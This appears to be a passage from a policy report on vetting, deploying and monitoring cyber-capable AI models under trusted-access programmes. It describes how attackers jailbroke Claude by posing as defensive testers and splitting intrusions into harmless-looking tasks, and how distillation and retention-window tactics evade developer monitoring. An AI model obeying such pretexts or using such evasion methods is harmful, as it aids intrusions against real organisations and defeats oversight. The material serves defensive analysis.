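If a smaller firm has none of these, it needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted document or client reference from a recent job. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up at the source. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

A good record is better evidence of skill than of honesty. One criminal described in Anthropic's misuse report claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted. An attacker who can find new flaws can earn a CVE credit like anyone else, and a state-backed group can register a company and wait a year before applying for access.

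A junior employee could apply in a company's name without telling anyone, so OpenAI and Anthropic both require an administrator to submit the application. OpenAI also makes the signatory declare that they have the necessary authority and internal approvals. Customers who use Claude through a cloud service must prove that they administer their cloud account by running a command in it.

This check shows that the applicant controls an account, but not that the organisation's leadership knows about the application or wants its staff to have the model. An intruder who has taken over the administrator's account would also pass, and would benefit from everything the real company had already proved about itself.

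### Why purpose is harder to check

A developer can confirm an applicant's identity with the government that issued their passport or the registry that records their company. Intentions are harder to check because no institution certifies them, and honest and dishonest applicants will describe their work in much the same words. An applicant's intentions can also change after the developer approves access.

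The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), which describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

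Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers got around this simply by asserting that they worked for legitimate security firms and that the model was taking part in defensive testing. According to the announcement Anthropic published with the report, they instead told Claude that it worked for such a firm.

The attackers also hid their purpose by having software break each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and give them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Most of the tools were open-source ones that real testers use, so they also revealed little about the purpose. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and people stepped in mainly to approve decisions such as starting an attack or choosing what data to take.

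Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September because the attackers' activity went on for so long. It then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent and banning accounts as it found them. By then, the group had already broken into some of its targets.

The attackers in this case deceived a model rather than bypassing a trusted access programme. Requiring proof of identity would have made their work harder, because a claim in a prompt would no longer have been enough. But a state can supply genuine documents and a real company, whose staff can then give the same false explanation on an application form.

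A reviewer can still ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a redacted contract or a reference from a past client, so that someone else can confirm the applicant's description. This works best for firms that test other people's systems, because they have clients. An independent researcher often has only a plan to show. OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

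### The systems to be tested

Both companies restrict customers to systems the customers own or have permission to test. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Applicants confirm this before most of the tests exist, so they are promising to follow a procedure.

A developer could demand stronger proof. For example, it could ask the applicant to place a code on the server they want to test, as companies that issue website certificates do. Only someone who controls the server could place the code there.

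Even checking that users have permission to test a system would leave a large gap, because attackers can develop an exploit on their own equipment. Anthropic's misuse report describes Chinese-speaking operators who had Claude write exploits for network security devices and test them on copies in their own lab. They then tried to use exploits on the same kind of devices belonging to several governments. A check on the test system would have found nothing wrong, because the operators controlled the lab equipment. Permission to test a system is therefore more informative for live networks than for software that anyone can install.

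### Checks after approval

The first review cannot establish someone's purpose, so a programme needs to keep checking people while they use the model. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cybersecurity rules, after identifying them through automated safeguards and investigations. The Cyber Verification Program requires most customers to let Anthropic keep data on their use so it can look for misuse.

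Some ongoing checks cover only security settings, which makes them easier to automate. OpenAI can withdraw approval from an individual who no longer has a qualifying hardware key, and who must then verify their identity again. Anthropic counts the users in its upper two tiers. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

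Companies also accept terms about their logins. OpenAI prints its participant addendum in English in OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of the application page. The addendum defines "approved access credentials" as the organisation's ID, its API keys (the codes that let its software use the model), and the specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer agrees to the following:

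- Only its own staff with a valid need may use the access.
- It may not share the credentials with third parties, or share or sell the capabilities without OpenAI's written consent.
- It must tell OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use, including use by its own staff for an unapproved purpose.
- It is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials.
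- Its application must be accurate, and it must report any important change.

A false answer is a material breach of contract, and OpenAI can end access without a refund. Naming users and keys lets an investigator trace a suspicious request to one person or one piece of software. The duty to report is weaker because it depends on the customer noticing the problem and being willing to admit it. None of these terms would deter a front company whose owners are ready to abandon it, and a stolen login belonging to a real contractor would pass every check described so far.

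Reselling creates a further difficulty because the developer has checked the security firm but not its clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a firm offers. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model, and the client receives only a report or fix that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model. OpenAI limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal use and directs firms that serve outside customers to a partner programme.

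### Government applicants

In April 2026, an anonymous source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. OpenAI had just demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defenders (Axios, *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026).

OpenAI has since made its Blue tier much easier to enter. In September, it promised Blue access to every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Proof that an applicant is a government body is now largely enough to get Blue access, so a town with one part-time computer technician gets the same approval as a federal agency with its own security centre. Each body must still request Red access separately.

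Anthropic asks government red teams for nearly the same evidence as corporate ones. They must give their name, leader and approximate size, and confirm that each test has permission. They also need professional certifications, public work or a redacted test report. Unlike companies, they don't have to provide proof of a wider security programme, such as an audit certificate.

National security work makes several of these checks harder.

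Private contractors do much of the government's security work, and a firm may claim to act for an agency when it does not, or when its contract covers something else. OpenAI's current form begins by asking whether the applicant is a government entity or directly supports work for one, and its government terms limit contractors to the approved government work. Neither the applicant's answer nor a copy of a contract shows that the agency wants this particular team to have the model. The safest check is to ask a named official at the agency to confirm the firm, the task and the end date, using contact details that did not come from the application.

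In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned of a higher risk of capabilities being passed on or repurposed when an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Even a defence contractor whose work is entirely defensive could therefore face closer questioning than a bank's security team.

An intelligence agency may be unable to give a commercial company its analysts' names and photographs, because a list of the model's users would be useful to a foreign spy service. The analysts may also have no public talks or published research, which Anthropic accepts as evidence of skill.

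OpenAI's organisational route helps because it lets companies go through a single check of the organisation instead of one for each user. An agency could go further by giving each analyst a permanent code number and keeping the list of names itself. The developer could still trace requests to one user and ask the agency to investigate. But the developer would be relying on the agency to vet its own staff and report its findings truthfully.

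**Shared accounts.** A government operations room may run around the clock, with each shift using the same workstation. If the shifts also shared a login, it would be impossible to tell which analyst sent a request. OpenAI (2026) prohibits customers from sharing login details between users and requires them to report unauthorised access promptly. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, approved these terms in April. Shifts can still share a workstation if each analyst signs in separately.

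A developer may need to check whether a user's citizenship restricts what it can give them. US export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An agency or contractor whose team includes foreign nationals should determine whether these rules apply before it assigns accounts. Location also matters because, in some countries, even a trustworthy employee may have no lawful way to refuse a government's demand for access. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over access, as well as whether someone could divert the capability.

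OpenAI began briefing the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) in April so that it could vet their agencies and sign them up, according to Axios. Automatic approval for Blue covers only US government bodies, so someone, most obviously the ally's own government, still has to confirm that an allied unit exists and that the applicant speaks for it. At Anthropic's highest tier, the US government also takes part in reviewing every organisation. An ally that applies there must accept that the US government will learn which of its teams wants the model, and perhaps what that team plans to test.

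### Which mistakes cost more

Any check will wrongly admit some applicants and wrongly reject others. As a hypothetical example, with numbers that do not come from either programme, suppose 5,000 people apply and 50 of them (1%) are malicious. Suppose also that the check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | about 4,700 | about 250 | 4,950 |
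| Malicious | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The check reduced the malicious share from 1 in 100 applicants to about 1 in 940 approved users. It wrongly rejected only a small fraction of honest applicants, but about 85% of the people it refused were honest because honest applicants far outnumbered malicious ones.

Adding a second check of the same quality would reduce the expected number of malicious users admitted from five to 0.5, but raise the number of honest people refused to about 480. This assumes the two checks fail independently, which is optimistic because a well-made front company that gets past one would probably get past the other. For the same reason, the five who get past a single check will tend to be the best prepared of the 50, and are likely to do more harm than five chosen at random.

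The developer also needs to recognise refused applicants who return under another name. Anthropic lets people reapply seven days after a refusal, which is fair to an honest person who sent the wrong document. But if a malicious applicant had an independent 10% chance of approval each time, seven attempts would give them a better than even chance of getting access.

Wrongful refusals are easy to overlook because the people affected have little influence. OpenAI admits that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some people from Blue, and it asked them to reapply without guaranteeing approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes losing access after more than a month and then failing the new check. Support staff said they could not change the result. This is one person's account, and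 OpenAI may have had a good reason for the second decision. But without an effective appeal process, a provider cannot easily find out how often its refusals are wrong.

The balance between the two errors depends on what a tier unlocks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports OpenAI's results on a set of requests for advanced attack work, such as linking several flaws into one exploit. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires the Red tier, completed 95% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol with the Blue tier completed 2%.

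On those figures, five malicious users at Blue would get little help with advanced attacks unless they could jailbreak the model. Refusing 250 honest applicants would probably do more harm, especially if many were small hospitals or water utilities with no other expert help, so a quick check and an easy appeal make sense at Blue. At Red, the same five people would have a model that helps with almost everything they ask, and one working exploit could affect thousands of organisations. A developer should accept more wrongful refusals at Red to keep them out, particularly if refused firms can still use a lower tier, as Anthropic allows while it reviews an application.

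Anthropic's Defense Access is harder to categorize. Its users have a restricted form of Mythos 5.2, so admitting the wrong person does little harm only as long as the remaining classifiers work.

Wrongly admitting or wrongly refusing an applicant is a serious error at Specialized Access. Someone wrongly admitted could rehearse an attack on a power grid, and a team wrongly refused might be the only one testing a payment network that a whole country uses. Because few organisations qualify, reviewers can telephone the grid operator, question the team leader and read the test plans. These checks can reduce both kinds of error, but they make applicants wait longer, and Anthropic sets no target for how long the reviews should take.

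## Choosing where the model runs and who can see its use

Once a developer has approved a customer, it has to decide whose computers the model will run on. Whoever runs the computers can usually read the requests, change the filters and turn the model off. The developer can let an agency use its ordinary service, put the model in a part of a commercial cloud reserved for government, or hand over a copy to run on a classified network that the developer cannot access.

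| | Developer's own service | Government region of a commercial cloud | Classified network cut off from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer, or a cloud company it trusts | The cloud company, on computers reserved for government | The agency or its cloud contractor |
| Who sees prompts and answers | The customer, the developer's automated systems, and sometimes a few of its reviewers | The customer, plus the cloud company or developer if the contract allows it | The customer |
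| Who can block a request | The developer | Whoever the contract puts in charge of the filters | The agency, if it runs a filter; otherwise only the model's trained refusals stand in the way |
| Who can switch the model off | The developer | The cloud company, or the developer if it kept that power | The agency or its contractor |

The middle arrangement varies most. A government region has its own data centres and security rules, but these do not determine who monitors the model. OpenAI runs its own safety filters in the cloud under its Pentagon deal, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Department of Defense's newer name). Anthropic also supplied its government models through cloud partners, but it had no control over them once they were running.

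A developer's control over its own service also gives the government a way to cut customers off. The directive of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Associated Press reported, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, so American defenders lost them too. Agencies can also lose access to a model. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that this had happened inside the NSA. An agency that builds its work around one supplier's model needs a backup.

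### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

The most detailed public account of a government deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply-chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed facts about Claude Gov.

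The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can stop some requests, but Claude Gov has only a limited monitor. It records a risk score for each prompt and cannot intervene or affect how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the department's prompts. Once the department has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A usage policy still applies, but Anthropic has no technical way to enforce it.

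Much of this rests on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it lacked control, because the government had justified the designation partly by claiming that the company could interfere with its models. But the government had an equally strong interest in proving him wrong and offered no evidence against him. On 17 March, a senior defence official warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. The official's next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Ramasamy's account is therefore fairly solid. Anthropic told a federal appeals court much the same in April. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's statement that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models.

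The department also controls when its model changes. A deployed model is static, so Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to update it. The department and its cloud providers then test the new model with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and humans. The court found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.

This protects the department from a model that changes without warning, but it can also delay safety fixes. On its own service, Anthropic took no more than three weeks to fix the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June. On a network it cannot reach, a developer would have to deliver the fix, wait for the customer to test it, and trust the customer to install it. The developer's main technical leverage is to withhold the next version. These models improve so fast that an agency would notice the loss within months,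 but withholding a new version would not stop misuse of the copy the agency already has.

### The conflict between secrecy and detecting misuse

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep suppliers from seeing how they use a model. Suppose an analyst asks the model for a way into a router that a foreign ministry uses. The prompt reveals the target, and the answer reveals how the agency plans to get in. If the supplier keeps both, a spy who breaks into its records learns about the operation before it begins. The ministry can then replace the router, and the agency may lose a source it spent years developing.

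The same secrecy stops the supplier from noticing when something goes wrong. Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because it could see a long run of suspicious activity on its own service, which it could not have seen on a classified network. If an agency employee used the model to break into a former partner's phone, or an intruder took over an analyst's account, only the agency could find out.

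An agency has strong reason to look for rogue employees and stolen accounts, because both threaten the agency. It has much less reason to report that its own leaders approved a use the contract forbids, and those leaders also hold the records of that use.

Developers and customers have tried to regain some of the lost oversight by keeping records for a limited time, leaving the records with the customer, or putting cleared staff on site. They may also be able to use hardware that proves which software is running. Each method helps with only some kinds of misuse.

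### Keeping records for 30 days

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required customers of its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, to let it or their cloud provider store prompts and answers for 30 days. Some customers had previously used Claude under zero data retention, where the developer analyses prompts and answers and then discards them.

A single prompt often gives too little information to recognize misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Neither question is alarming by itself, but together they look like preparation for an attack. Some jailbreaks also become visible only over many requests,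 such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that, by default, no one at Anthropic can read the stored material. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the material after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic holds the records of customers who reach Claude directly or through its own platform on Amazon's cloud. For customers who use Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, the records stay with the cloud company.

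The stored records are worth stealing, because a month of them from a team using Mythos could contain unfixed flaws and working exploits for them. A patient attacker can also spread an operation over more than 30 days, so that records of the first steps are gone before the last steps look suspicious. Keeping records longer would make it possible to catch more of these attacks, but it would also give a thief more to take.

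Anthropic lets eligible organisations in its Cyber Verification Program keep zero retention for Mythos 5.2 if they already had it, until a replacement is ready. It has made a similar exception for some Fable customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the classifiers still check Fable traffic as it passes and that the company can withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse. But without stored records, no one can connect requests made in different weeks.

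### Leaving the records with the customer

The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, many of them banks and other regulated companies that could not easily let a supplier hold their data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen logins, and send any warning straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

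For many organisations, this is a good compromise. A bank can find out that someone has stolen an employee's login without letting Anthropic's staff read its clients' data. But no one at Anthropic reads the warnings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, so the customer needs people to deal with them. A small contractor with no one on duty outside working hours might not read an accurate warning from Friday evening until Monday.

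The system would warn the intelligence agency using the model, whose security staff would want to catch a rogue analyst. It would not help Anthropic find out that the agency itself had approved a prohibited use. It may also miss an attacker who spreads the work across several customers' accounts, unless the automated systems can compare records that different customers hold. Claude Gov's monitor already keeps risk scores where Anthropic cannot see them, so having the customer hold the records would change little for Claude Gov, but giving an outside overseer the right to see the warnings would change more.

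The system also needs a connection to the customer's storage. Anthropic lists its own services and the commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as platforms for it. Someone would have to install the detection software inside a classified network and keep it up to date.

### Supplier staff with clearances

A developer can also send staff with security clearances. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a basis for doing this when it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement keeps cleared OpenAI staff involved.

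TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a *Financial Times* report, based on anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA. They reportedly help the agency use Mythos and adapt it to particular tasks. It is unclear whether they take part in live operations, and the NSA neither confirmed nor denied the report.

If the report is right, it does not contradict the court's finding. An engineer working at the NSA might see prompts that Anthropic as a company cannot. But secrecy rules would probably stop the engineer from describing them to anyone at headquarters without the right clearance, possibly including the people who decide whether to keep supplying the model.

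Six people could see only a small part of what a large agency does, and the agency would choose which projects they saw. Their reported job is to make the model more useful, not to check whether the agency follows the rules. An engineer who spends a year helping a team succeed may also be reluctant to report that team. Cleared staff would be more useful as monitors if the contract gave them the right to inspect a random sample of records and named another cleared person to whom they could report problems.

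### Hardware that proves which software is running

A developer that cannot see the prompts might still want proof that its monitor is switched on. A method called attestation can provide some of this. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret key into the chip, which the chip never reveals.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it is loading. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
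3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its key.
4. A checking system confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If they match, the checking system releases the key that decrypts the model's weights.

With this method, a developer could make the weights unusable unless its approved monitor was running alongside them. The proof contains no prompts, so an agency could pass it to the developer without revealing an operation. If the network is isolated, the checking system would have to run inside it, or a person would have to carry the signed results out.

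Attestation can confirm which software is running but not how people use it. An agency could run the approved monitor and ignore every warning it produced. Attestation also depends on chips that resist tampering by their owner. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) report in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that current AI chips do not yet resist tampering well enough. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the features that isolate memory and verify code depend on a protected area in a separate processor, and makers of commercial chips do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. This is a serious gap when the customer keeps the chip in its own building. Someone could also get data out by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone.

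Better chips will take years because makers have to design these features in from the start. For now, attestation is more useful for catching mistakes and remote intruders than for ensuring that a determined government keeps its commitments.

### Protecting the weights

A copy of the weights at a customer's site also gives thieves another place to steal them from. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that each can probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

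| Level | Attackers it can probably withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at no one in particular | Multifactor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and dishonest insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
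| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed increasingly about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Companies do not publish their levels, but if the guess is roughly right, a capable foreign intelligence service could probably steal a model from its developer.

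The limit on how fast data can leave works because model weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets out no more than one megabit per second. Copying the whole model would take about 93 days of continuous transfer, but the same connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of ordinary answers every second. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work in practice, and some thought they would severely hamper legitimate use. The limit also doesn't stop a thief who can remove the disks.

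RAND lists additional, less secure copies of a model among the ways a thief can get around good defences. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. With five copies, the chance of losing at least one is about 10% if the risks are independent. A thief needs only one copy, and improving security at the developer does not protect a weaker copy elsewhere.

The risks are unlikely to be equal, and a classified network may be safer than the developer's own. It has no connection to the public internet, armed guards may protect it, and its users have passed background checks that a private company cannot match. RAND's SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive classified information, but this is only one item on a long list, so a Top Secret network does not automatically reach SL5. The same applies at SL4, which requires compliance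 with FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud security. Claude received authorisation at that standard in 2025, but a buyer could not tell from this whether the hosting site met SL4's other requirements.

Classified networks also attract the most capable attackers, who may already have spent years trying to get in. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems in 2026, so an agency that wants a copy should first check whether it has fixed them.

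The developer would have little chance of detecting such a theft. RAND recommends monitoring every copy of the weights from SL2 upwards, but a developer that cannot reach the network has to rely on the agency to do this. If the agency discovers a theft and keeps it secret to protect an investigation, the developer and other defenders may go on assuming that attackers do not have the model.

Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of a standard for SL5, the highest security level, in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at AI companies and from former officials. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

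The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated areas within a network that is cut off from the outside. Each enclave stays in one building and runs only tested and signed code. Any transfer too large for its restricted connection must travel on encrypted disks. Two people must approve critical operations. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, an area where an intelligence agency has an advantage.

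These rules suit a company that uses its strongest model internally, the draft's main case. An isolated network cannot accept requests over the internet, so the rules do not suit a service that thousands of customers use online. A developer that needed SL5 for a cyber-capable model might therefore have to choose between keeping it in-house and placing copies at a few equally secure government sites.

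Engineers who adapt a model at a customer's site bring knowledge of how the developer builds and improves it, and that knowledge needs protection as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to such knowledge, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation.

A developer and an agency can reduce the added risk by having several agencies share one government copy, if their secrecy rules allow it. They can also agree in advance on who may copy the weights, how quickly the agency must report a suspected theft, and what happens to an old version when a new one arrives, since an old copy left on a server can still be used to write exploits.

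### The shortage of chips on classified networks

An agency with approval and a secure building still needs computers that can run the model. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, May 2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, described a shortage of suitable chips on the classified networks, citing unnamed current and former officials. The White House declined to discuss the shortage and criticised the reporting as selective and unverified.

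According to the officials, the newest versions of ChatGPT required NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, which need a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. The CIA, the NSA and other agencies that use classified clouds had too few of these chips to test or use those versions. Mythos worked better on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. To get around the shortage, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's designation.

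Hardware therefore helped determine which company's model the NSA could use. But even with enough chips, the NSA would have needed a separate agreement with OpenAI, because the company's Pentagon contract did not cover the agency.

The White House approved a request for $9 billion, part of it for facilities that can support Grace Blackwell chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Congress still had to approve the money and that the administration was redirecting another $800 million to buy computing capacity sooner. Money alone could not solve the problem quickly, because Amazon cannot simply convert an ordinary data centre. It runs most of the agencies' classified AI models in data centres that are physically separate from its commercial ones and follow stricter security rules.

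A bank that rents a model over the internet can switch to a new version the day it is released, but an intelligence agency may have to wait for a secure facility to be built. In the meantime, the agency can work on some problems using the newest models, which already run on unclassified networks. Former officials warned that this could expose classified information, because even a question with every name removed may reveal what the agency is looking for.

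## Preventing leaks from approved customers

Each approved customer exposes the model to more people, computers and suppliers, wherever it runs. Unapproved people can then get access to the model, a copy of it, or an exploit made with it. A developer can close a stolen account within minutes but cannot recall a stolen model or exploit, so the controls on those have to prevent the first leak.

| What leaks | What an outsider can do with it | What ends the harm | Main controls | Signs of failure |
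|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Ask for anything the account allows | Closing the account | Named users, strong logins, permissions that expire | Logins at odd hours or from new places; requests unrelated to the customer's systems |
| The model, by theft of its weights | Run it without filters for as long as they like | Nothing, though the model slowly becomes outdated | Few copies, isolated machines, limits on outgoing data | Large or steady outgoing transfers; missing disks |
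| The model, by imitation of its answers | Run a weaker copy for as long as they like | Nothing, as with stolen weights | Limits on volume, comparison across accounts | Many accounts sending similar questions that cover a subject systematically |
| Exploits and flaw reports | Attack any system that still has the flaw | Fixing every affected machine | Few exploits, stored apart from the reports and deleted after the fix | Bulk downloads of reports; a real attack that matches an internal exploit |

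### Stolen and borrowed access

Most customers use the model over the internet and never hold its weights, so an intruder in their network can steal only their access to the model and their stored results. Even a short intrusion matters, because Anthropic's engineers made a request and had a complete attack by the next morning.

Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, recommends ordinary security measures for restricted programmes. "Least privilege" means giving each person only the permissions their job requires, and "just-in-time access" means that a permission lapses when the job ends. For example, a contractor who spends two weeks reviewing a bank's payment software should have access to the model only for those two weeks and only from the bank's own machines. Underhill also advises organisations to keep preview models separate from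 their other systems and to audit contractors' permissions regularly.

The service should also check, for every request, that the account is approved to use that particular model. A contractor may have a good reason to use an ordinary version of Claude, but permission to use that version should not give access to any other model.

Spotting an intruder takes information from both the developer, which can see what an account asks for, and the customer, which knows what its staff should be working on. If a water utility tells the developer that four people will test its control software during office hours, a fifth user who asks about web browsers at midnight stands out. Filters that look only for malicious requests would miss an unauthorized user who asks harmless questions. On a classified network, the agency has to compare requests with its staff's assigned work itself.

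A customer can also leave a decoy login where an intruder would find it. No honest employee has a reason to use it, so any attempt to log in with it is a fairly reliable warning.

### Two ways to copy a model

A thief can copy the weights only from sites run by the developer, its cloud companies, or any agency with its own copy. RAND's security levels for weights apply to each of these sites.

Anyone who can question a model can still copy part of it through its answers, a method called distillation:

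1. The copier prepares a large set of questions that cover the skill they want.
2. They send the questions to the model, usually through many accounts so that no single one looks unusual.
3. They throw away the answers that turn out to be wrong.
4. They train their own model to give the remaining answers.

A distilled copy of a model is usually weaker than the original, but the copy's owner controls it completely. Foreign organisations, mainly in China, were already distilling American models on an industrial scale through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, according to a White House memorandum summarised in a letter from 35 members of the US House of Representatives (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026).

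Copying a model is hard to detect when the questions are spread across many accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that a copier wants a million answers. Spread over 5,000 accounts and 50 days, that is four questions per account per day, which looks like ordinary use. A trusted access programme makes it harder to spread the questions this way because the copier can't easily get 5,000 false customers through the checks. If the copier sent them all through one approved customer instead, that account would send 20,000 a day, which is easier to notice.

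Even 20,000 requests a day might not look strange, because a company scanning a large body of code also sends many. The subject of the requests is better evidence than their number. A real customer keeps returning to its own software, while someone trying to copy the model needs variety and has little interest in fixing any particular program.

An approved account is much more useful than a public one to someone trying to copy a model through distillation. If the results of Lee, Foote and colleagues hold for large models, a copy picks up little of a skill that the original does not show. A model distilled from Fable should therefore learn little about writing exploits, because Fable's classifiers block those answers. A Mythos customer with permission to develop exploits receives answers that could be used to copy that skill.

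Developers can make copying a model less rewarding by limiting requests and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is useful for training a copy. They can also compare accounts that share payment details, network addresses or wording. None of these measures works on a network the developer cannot see. An agency or contractor with its own copy of the model could collect as many answers as its chips allowed, and the only safeguards would be its contract and its own records.

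### Exploits and flaw reports

The model's outputs are the easiest thing to steal, since an exploit can fit in an email while the model's weights may fill many disks. A customer's reports may also contain far more unfixed flaws than before, because the model finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

A customer can reduce this risk in advance by asking for fewer exploits. For many flaws, the report alone makes it clear that a fix is worthwhile. If a team needs a working exploit to settle a disagreement about severity, it can run the exploit on an isolated machine, record the result, and delete the code once the fix is released. The software's maintainer often needs only the flaw's location and a way to trigger it, so the team doesn't have to send the exploit.

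The House members asked the National Cyber Director for a framework that separates findings fit for publication from those that only the affected company or vetted defenders should see, with restricted government channels for the most sensitive. It would cover exploit code, chains of linked flaws, and lists of the software that depends on a flawed component. In their letter, the members warn against publishing a "target map for adversaries". A list of the components that most of the internet relies on would be useful to an attacker even if it mentioned no flaws.

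To trace a leak, a customer can give each recipient a slightly different version of a report or exploit, for example by making harmless changes to names in the code. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the differences show whose it was. A marked copy is much stronger evidence of a leak than an attacker using a flaw that the customer found the week before, because another model may have found the same flaw independently.

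### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and then used it regularly. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

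The group gathered information about unreleased AI models in a private channel on Discord, a chat service. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group's members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is the best evidence that the access was real, because screenshots are easy to fake.

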